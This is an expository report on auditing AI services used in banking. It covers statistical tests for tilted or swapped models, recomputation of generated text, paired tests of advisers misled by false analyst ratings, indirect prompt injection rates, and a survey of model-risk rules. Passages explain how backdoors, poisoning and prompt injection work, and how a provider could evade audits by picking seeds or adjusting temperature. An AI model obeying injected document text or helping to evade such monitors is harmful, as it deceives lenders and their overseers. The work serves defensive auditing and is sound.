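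*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares the service's answer to each prompt with many answers from the trusted copy, typically 100. It scores each answer by how the copy ranks its tokens, then finds where the service's answer falls among the others. If the service matches the trusted copy, every place is equally likely. A tester who suspects a tilt could instead rank the opinions by their number of favourable words. If the service's opinion fell in the upper half 70% of the time, she would need about 47 opinions from the service for an 80% chance of detecting the tilt. Clustering would not raise this number, because each opinion is compared with others on the same company.

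The threat model for the rank-based test also includes a provider that alters only some of its answers, so the audit prompts, like canary queries, have to look like ordinary requests. A bank can use its own past requests, replacing the company names if they would reveal the test.

An adviser that searches for information can also be biased in what it looks up. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often the service and the trusted copy choose each tool. Suppose the copy opens a company's accounts in 60% of runs and the news in 40%, while the service opens each in 50%. The squared differences add up to 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The tester compares this total with the totals that chance produces between two samples from the copy.

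### When the model is closed

Many providers don't release their models, so the bank can't run a trusted copy. It can only compare the service's current answers with ones it saved earlier. The bank has to repeat this comparison regularly, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) studies how to do so at low cost. A change to the service's standing instructions also counts, even if the model stays the same.

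Like repeated validation runs, this method misses a tilt that was there from the start. It also finds many changes that have nothing to do with manipulation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried services every hour and compared each day's probabilities with those of the day before. It found 37 suspected changes across 29 services from seven providers, even though it flagged only very large jumps. When the researchers asked about some of these changes, two providers declined to give details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly. A bank's contract could require the provider to announce changes, and the bank could investigate any that weren't announced.

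### A test that may stop at any time

A bank that monitors a service continuously has another problem. If it repeats an ordinary 5% test after every new opinion, it will almost certainly get a false alarm eventually. Wald's test avoids this but requires the tester to know the altered distribution in advance. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use a method called testing by betting, which learns the difference as it goes along:

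1. The trusted model and the service answer the same prompt.
2. A scoring program gives each answer a number between 0 and 1. For credit opinions, this could measure how favourable the wording is.
3. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier answers, places a bet on how the two scores will differ.
4. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′), where b is the trusted model's score and b′ is the service's.
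5. She raises the alarm if the stake reaches 20.

If both sets of scores have the same distribution, the multiplier averages 1 whatever the network bets. As in Wald's test, the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the tester can check the stake after every prompt and stop at any time.

Suppose the network has learned a bet that multiplies the stake by 1.2 when the service's opinion is the more favourable one and by 0.8 when it is the less favourable one. With an honest service, each happens half the time. If the service's opinion is the more favourable one 60% of the time, the logarithm of the stake grows by

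0.6 · ln(1.2) + 0.4 · ln(0.8) ≈ 0.020

per prompt on average, and reaches ln(20) after about 150 prompts. The real test takes longer, because the network first has to learn which bet works.

Richter and colleagues tried the test on models they had trained to write more toxic text. With up to 2,000 prompts, it detected almost 80% of even the smallest changes, and it needed fewer prompts for larger ones. About 100 prompts were enough in nearly every run to distinguish two models with very different translation quality. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three unaltered models. With only 24 runs per model, this means at most one false alarm each, so the mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence than the experiment.

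The tester doesn't need the service's parameters, but she needs the trusted model's answers and a good scoring program. If the program gives "stable" and "uncertain" the same score, the test can't detect a preference for one over the other. She can also set a tolerance to allow for harmless updates, but the test will then miss any manipulation within it.

Richter and colleagues add that the test isn't designed to detect isolated changes such as backdoors. If someone has tilted the model's opinions on only one company, prompts about a thousand others will not reveal it. The tester should therefore include prompts about the companies that would gain most from a better opinion.

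### Recomputing the text

All these tests need many opinions because honest texts vary. A tester can remove most of this variation by repeating the service's random draws. Computers generate random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A tester who has the model, prompt, settings and seed can work out which token an honest service would have chosen at each position. Checking a service this way is a form of inference verification, where inference means running a trained model.

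Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly when they recomputed honestly generated text. Rounding causes the few mismatches, so the researchers measure how serious each one is. To choose each token, the software adds a random number to the model's score for every candidate and picks the candidate with the highest total. The researchers measure the gap between that total and the total of the token that the service reported.

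Suppose the recomputed totals are 5.30 for "stable" and 5.29 for "positive", and the service wrote "positive". The gap is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If the total for "positive" were 4.10, the gap would be 1.20, and someone should investigate. The tester averages the gaps over many tokens and compares that average with the averages from honest runs on different computers.

With about 300 tokens, this method almost perfectly separated the approved model from a heavily quantised version, while subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. In a test closer to tilted wording, Karvonen and colleagues made the software choose 1% of tokens at random from the leading candidates, ignoring the model's probabilities. This is about the same share of tokens as the tilt affected in the credit opinions. The method found this fault with modest samples in a small Llama model. In a larger model whose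 honest runs varied more, the average gap did not reveal the fault when the software chose between the two leading tokens. A measure that gave more weight to rare, large gaps worked better.

Recomputation takes less time than generating the original text, because the tester already has all the tokens and the model can process them all at once. But the provider has to share the seed and settings, and *TensorCommitments* (2026) points out that recomputing also requires the model's parameters and a lot of memory. The bank should set the seed itself, because a provider that chooses the seed could generate several genuine texts and submit the most favourable one.

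If the provider won't cooperate but the model is public, the tester can send requests at temperature zero and recompute the answers. This checks the model but not the random draw, which doesn't happen at that setting. The tester can also measure the average probability that the trusted model assigns to the service's tokens. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that this takes five to ten times as many samples for some changes. They also found that a provider could adjust the temperature to make the average look normal, after which the check did little better than guessing.

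Two other kinds of evidence are less useful against tilted wording. A provider can send a compressed record of the model's internal calculations, and such a record exposed heavy quantisation within two tokens. However, the provider could write any text it liked, run the model on that text and send a correct record. The record shows that the model processed the text, but not who chose the words. A cryptographic proof can be much stronger, but one method cited by Karvonen and colleagues took 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 500-token opinion would take about 15 days.

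The bank doesn't have to recompute every opinion. In *VeriLLM* (2025), the provider commits to its results before the checker's sample is drawn at random. The provider also can't tell test requests from live ones.

### Advisers misled by their documents

Recomputation shows that the approved model wrote the opinion from the prompt it received. If the prompt contained a misleading document, the recomputed opinion will be just as misleading. An adviser may read company reports, news and other analysts' opinions, and anyone who writes one of these can influence its opinion without access to the model. Zeng and colleagues classify this as a threat to systems already in operation.

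A tester can look for this weakness by giving the adviser two versions of a document that differ only in something that should not affect its opinion, then comparing the answers. Software engineers call the general method metamorphic testing. It is useful when nobody knows the correct answer but it is clear how two answers should be related. In an example from *LLMORPH* (2026), adding random spaces to a question about glaciers should leave the answer unchanged.

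In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) ran a test of this kind on 8,868 analyst reports, each about 4,000 tokens long. The first sentence of every report gives the analyst's rating of the company as bullish, neutral or bearish. Each model read the report with the original rating, with a false rating, and with the first sentence removed, and then had to give its own rating.

The study's text gives the average agreement with the false rating as about 30%, but the results for the 19 models average 38%. Not all of this agreement can be attributed to the false sentence, because a model might have given the same rating without it. When the rating sentence was removed, GPT-5 still gave the analyst's original rating in 87.4% of cases. The false rating always differed from the original, so at most 12.6% of these answers could have matched it. With the false rating present, 33.5% did, so the sentence raised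 agreement by at least 20.9 percentage points.

| Model | Agreement with the analyst, rating removed | Agreement with the false rating | Minimum effect of the false rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 33.5% | 21 points |
| GPT-4 | 89.5% | 48.8% | 38 points |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 79.5% | 35.9% | 15 points |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 91.0% | 46.0% | 37 points |
| Mistral-7B | 78.8% | 60.4% | 39 points |
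| gemma-7b | 87.6% | 11.5% | None shown |

The GPT-5 figure needs a small correction because its results by industry imply an average of about 85% in the first column. With that correction, the minimum effect is about 18 points. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the numbers may not apply to the newest ones.

The effect also varied by industry. GPT-5 agreed with the false rating in 50% of reports on communication services and 27% of those on financial services. Since analysts had rated 72% of the companies bullish, most of the false ratings made a company look worse. A bank worried about overly favourable opinions should test upward changes to ratings separately.

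The analysts' ratings in these data were no use for predicting returns, which weakens the objection that a sensible reader would give them some weight. Analysts were right about 33% of the time, as were most models that saw their ratings. Calling every company neutral would have been right 40% of the time. Hu and Zhao also removed all sentences with strongly opinionated words, which raised most models' accuracy by a few points. No model reached 40%, so the improvement is weak evidence that the models had learned to judge companies independently. Removing ratings before the adviser reads a report is still a sensible precaution, because it prevents the adviser from copying them.

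### Making a paired test reliable

Since an adviser's rating can change between two identical runs, the tester needs a comparison group of pairs of runs in which the document stays the same. Suppose the rating changes in 5% of those pairs, and in 26% of pairs where someone inserts a false rating into the document before the second run. About 43 pairs of each kind give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the false rating raises the share only to 10%, she needs about 430 of each. She should also compare the wording, because an opinion can become more favourable while its rating stays neutral.

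The two documents must contain the same facts. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) used a language model to change the tone of earnings-call transcripts and a second instance of the same model to look for invented figures. It discarded every version that didn't meet the highest standard. But two instances of one model can miss the same errors, a risk that Informa Connect also describes. A simple program that compares every number in the two versions would be an independent check.

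Even carefully chosen pairs will produce some false alarms. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 paired tests of three language models. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), people reviewed 967 cases in which a model had apparently broken the expected relation, and only 62% were real faults. Many of the false alarms came from tasks with more than one correct answer. Credit opinions often allow more than one correct answer too, so a person should read the changed opinions before the bank blames the adviser.

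An adviser that rated every company neutral would pass any test that requires its rating to stay the same, such as a test of whether it ignores a false rating. So the tester also needs pairs in which the opinion should change. For example, she can double a company's debt in the document and check that the opinion gets worse.

Some advisers also take actions, such as placing trades, and a document might contain text meant to direct them. In a public competition with 13 general-purpose models, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found that such attempts succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time, depending on the model. *INFUSE* (2026) ran the same tasks both with and without hostile content and judged 19.6% of the attacked runs compromised. Neither figure is an estimate for financial advisers. *AutoRedTrader* (2026) tests trading agents in simulated markets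 by slightly changing the sentiment, framing or emphasis of financial texts.

Success rates also depend heavily on how the tester measures success. In *INFUSE*, GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of ordinary tasks according to a language-model judge, but only 37.5% according to executable tests. A bank testing a trading adviser can avoid this problem by comparing the orders placed with and without the suspect document.

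The bank can test live opinions in the same way. If an adviser reads ten documents about a company, the bank can run it again ten times, leaving out a different document each time. If the opinion changes a lot, it depends on the missing document. That may simply be the annual report, but if it is an anonymous article, the bank should check the article before it lends. When two documents make the same false claim, leaving out only one may not change the opinion much, so the bank should also leave out all documents from the same source together.

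## What financial supervisors require firms to test

Rescoring past applications, rerunning old versions of a model and testing it with attacks all cost money, so whether a bank does any of this depends partly on its supervisor. Nearly every supervisor expects banks to compare predictions with real outcomes, but that would not reveal a small swap of scores between applicants. Four other supervisory expectations could reveal one: independent validation, adversarial evaluation, access to purchased models, and change control, which limits who can change a model and records each change.

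### Which rules apply, and to whom

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that American banks used until 2026. On April 17, 2026, these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). *Model Risk Management* (OCC, 2026), a bulletin issued the same day, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models.

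The revised guidance is not binding, and the agencies will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. They can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers machine-learning models that score borrowers or flag payments, but excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own.

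On November 4, 2026, the OCC addressed the excluded systems in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for AI, following an executive order. The framework isn't binding either. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC does not even expect banks to assess themselves against it, and Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes its language as largely permissive, listing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. State examiners have had their own AI framework since September. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, including many too small for the federal guidance to matter much.

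The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* introduced a Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework in February 2026. The framework creates no new legal obligations, but ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) predicts that examiners and contract negotiators will refer to it. Its control objectives, which KPMG counts at 230, extend the general AI framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Treasury framework draws partly on SR 11-7, which the agencies replaced two months after the framework's release.

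NIST also has a 2026 draft on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Public comments on it closed in October. NIST doesn't supervise banks and its guidance is voluntary, so a bank would have to follow the draft only if a supervisor or a contract adopted it.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) sets legal requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess the creditworthiness of individuals. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but legislators postponed them to December 2, 2027. The Act's entry on credit scoring explicitly excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and its list of high-risk uses contains neither trading models nor credit opinions on companies. A consumer lender therefore has to meet Article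 15, while a payment firm with a fraud model or a bank with an AI adviser on corporate loans usually doesn't.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority published its model risk principles, SS1/23, in 2023. Since May 2024 they have applied to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The principles are expectations, not rules, but a named senior manager is accountable for how the bank meets them. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, including risk from generative AI and agents. Breaking a MAS guideline is not an offence, but MAS may consider it when assessing the firm's risk.

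| Text | Outcome monitoring | Independent validation | Adversarial evaluation | Change control | Access to a vendor's model | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (2011, replaced) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Test results and explanations | No |
| Revised American guidance (2026) | Yes | Objective challenge, no set structure | No | Not specifically | Understanding of design and data | No |
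| OCC framework (2026) | Yes | Yes | Names attacks | Attention to model and vendor changes | Visibility of changes | No |
| Treasury framework (2026) | Yes | Yes | Security and resilience in general | Yes | Controls on suppliers | No |
| EU AI Act, credit scoring | Yes | No, the provider assesses itself | In effect, yes | Yes | For supervisors, not buyers | From December 2, 2027 |
| UK SS1/23 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Validation to the bank's own standard | Expectation |
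| Singapore's proposed guidelines | Yes | In proportion to risk | Testing in proportion to risk | Yes | Controls on suppliers | No |

The Treasury row is based on the NIST framework, which lists monitoring during operation, assessment by people who did not develop the system, evaluation of security and resilience, and change management.

### What monitoring and validation would find

Under the revised American guidance, a bank compares its model's outputs with real outcomes and considers adjusting the model if it finds material errors or persistent deviations beyond its own performance thresholds. The agencies don't set those thresholds, so a bank can keep thresholds too loose to detect the transfers and small exchanges of scores in the ten-band example.

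Validation goes further. Validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data, and may compare it with other models. Such a comparison could expose customers who have bought a trigger for a backdoored lending model. The agencies also advise banks to consider risk across all their models together, including how the models depend on one another. A bank that took this seriously would track correlations between models, which is how the changes at Two Sigma came to light. (Two Sigma is an investment adviser, so its $90 million in penalties came from the securities regulator, and none of this banking guidance applied to it.)

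A bank can validate a model without ever checking that the live system is still running the approved version. The 2011 American guidance came closer to that check with "process verification", in which the bank confirms that every component works as designed and that the input data remain accurate. A validator could do this by rescoring applications with a frozen copy of the approved model. SS1/23 has a similar section on process verification, covering input data, code and reports. The revised American guidance doesn't use the term and leaves the matter to each bank's judgement.

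The agencies have also become less specific about who validates. In 2011 they wrote that validators should generally not develop or use the model. The 2026 text still describes "effective challenge" by objective experts with sufficient independence, but under it the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on how the bank organises its staff. That could suit a small, capable team, but it is less reassuring when the suspected manipulator is on the team.

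European lenders may not get an outside check either. The AI Act lets the provider of a credit-scoring system, meaning the firm that develops it or has it developed, carry out its own conformity assessment. A bank that builds its own scoring model is the provider, so it assesses the model itself.

The American agencies' definition of a model leaves another gap because it excludes deterministic rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Suppose a model refuses an applicant and a separate line of software then approves everyone on a certain list. The fault is in a rule that the guidance doesn't cover, not in the model's code, parameters or outputs. Under Britain's SS1/23, banks should consider applying their model controls to complex decision rules that materially affect the business. The SS1/23 definition of a model also includes qualitative outputs, so it could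 cover a written credit opinion.

### Who may alter a model

SR 11-7 called on banks to apply change control to a model's code to ensure that it "cannot be altered except by approved parties" and that they could audit a log of every change. This closely fits the Two Sigma case, though a researcher could have argued that parameters in a database are not code, much as people argued over whether Wu had changed his models or only their calibration. Still, an examiner who found such a database open to numerous employees could have cited the guidance.

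The revised model risk guidance no longer tells banks to stop unapproved people from editing a model. It mentions the frequency and scope of model changes as a factor in when to validate, and it recommends clear policies and effective controls in general terms. American banks still have other reasons to control changes, because safety-and-soundness standards require internal controls and examiners review how banks manage changes to their technology.

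The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, investment firms and most other financial firms to record, test, assess, approve and verify all changes to their computer systems. The requirement also covers fraud-detection and trading systems, which makes it more useful than Article 15 of the AI Act against an insider who edits parameters.

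Change control protects much less against poisoned data. When a lender retrains its model every month on a dishonest broker's records, the right person still approves each new version and the log is still complete.

Services that a bank buys can change without any action by the bank. According to Steptoe, the OCC recognises that a single validation may not be enough for a system whose behaviour changes through updates, prompts or a vendor's modifications. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* reports that state examiners may ask for vendor inventories and records of recent platform changes, even from a bank that claims to use no AI. Such records would help a bank work out when an AI adviser's wording changed, but not detect a bias that was there from the start.

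### Attack tests and purchased models

Article 15 is the most explicit of these texts about attacks. It requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Providers must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks including data poisoning, the corruption of pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make the model err. Article 15 doesn't explicitly require an adversarial evaluation. However, Article 9 requires testing to ensure that the system complies with the Act's technical requirements, including those in Article 15, and a provider could hardly show that a system resists hostile inputs without trying some.

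The words "unauthorised third parties" limit what this requirement achieves. A thief who alters a loan application clearly qualifies, but a researcher with a valid password is not obviously a third party, and a bank that deceives its own auditor certainly isn't. A cautious bank would read the list of attacks more broadly, since poisoning is the same attack whoever carries it out. The words "where appropriate" also let the provider decide how thoroughly to look for attacks. Two lenders could both claim to comply after testing their models against quite different attackers, such as one who can make only small changes to numbers and one who can also switch categories.

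In the US, the OCC's framework lists data and model poisoning as threats, along with prompt injection, in which hidden instructions mislead a language model, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. In the framework, the OCC (2026) tells examiners that the April principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic models. The April principles don't mention attacks. Examiners are therefore prompted to ask about poisoning when a language model helps with underwriting, but not by the guidance written for ordinary credit and fraud models, although the poisoning and evasion experiments on financial data mostly concern ordinary models.

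Among the systems it covers, the framework gives priority to the uses with the worst consequences. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) notes that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the next. Higher tiers may warrant more rigorous testing, but the OCC assigns no fixed controls to any tier, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). Supervisors are now asking mostly about AI agents. Sources told Reuters that American regulators are asking whether banks can limit these agents, audit their decisions and shut them down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Such an audit trail would help to reconstruct a manipulated decision once somebody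 suspected it.

None of the texts gives a bank the right to inspect a model it buys. The American agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, and advise the bank to understand the model's design and development data and to monitor its results. A bank can do all of this without seeing the parameters, but it then can't replay the model independently or repeat the training. British banks should satisfy themselves that a vendor's model has been validated as strictly as their own models. That gives a bank a reason to reject a vendor that withholds information, which may be as effective as a right of access if enough banks do it.

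Supervisors have more power than buyers to obtain information. Under the AI Act, the authorities can see a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, and can demand source code if other checks have proved insufficient. American examiners can ask for any of a bank's records. A supervisor who uses these powers doesn't have to rely on a sample that the lender selected.

### Do the rules assume that manipulation leaves traces?

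One criticism of model risk rules is that they rely on manipulation being visible in a model's outputs. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* describes SR 11-7 as designed to fight the risk of using bad models. Bad models can usually be detected by their poor predictions, but a competent manipulator keeps most of the predictions good. The monitoring sections of the revised guidance support this criticism, because the bank reacts when performance departs from what it expected. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* adds that, for generative AI, the April text left bankers to sort out many concerns for themselves.

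The usual reply is that supervisors already have the tools they need. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. In a comment to the White House science office, the banks' lobby (CBA, 2025) wanted the existing guidance on models and vendors to apply to AI and complained mainly that supervisors interpreted it inconsistently. On this view, validation and change control already cover the design, the data and the people with access, as well as the outputs.

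A bank that followed SR 11-7 would have had logs, restricted access, verified inputs and validators with no stake in the result, which together are a serious obstacle to an insider. The same is true of firms that follow SS1/23 or the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. The American guidance now in force offers much less protection, because it keeps validation but omits the earlier sentence on unapproved alterations. Competent banks may control changes anyway, but Two Sigma was a sophisticated firm and still left its parameter database open to unapproved changes for years.

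Validation under any of these texts will miss a backdoor if validators see only ordinary applications. It will also miss false expenses entered by a loan officer unless somebody compares the inputs with an outside source. In both cases, a bank can validate and document everything, comply in full, and still have no trusted reference for checking a particular decision.

The American agencies may return to the subject. In April they announced a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has called for an assessment of whether existing AI guidance is "fit for the future". Restoring the 2011 sentence on who may alter a model, and extending it to parameters and decision rules, would cost large banks little because most should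 already be controlling such changes. Attack tests for credit and fraud models would cost more, and the agencies would first have to decide what kind of attacker a bank should assume.
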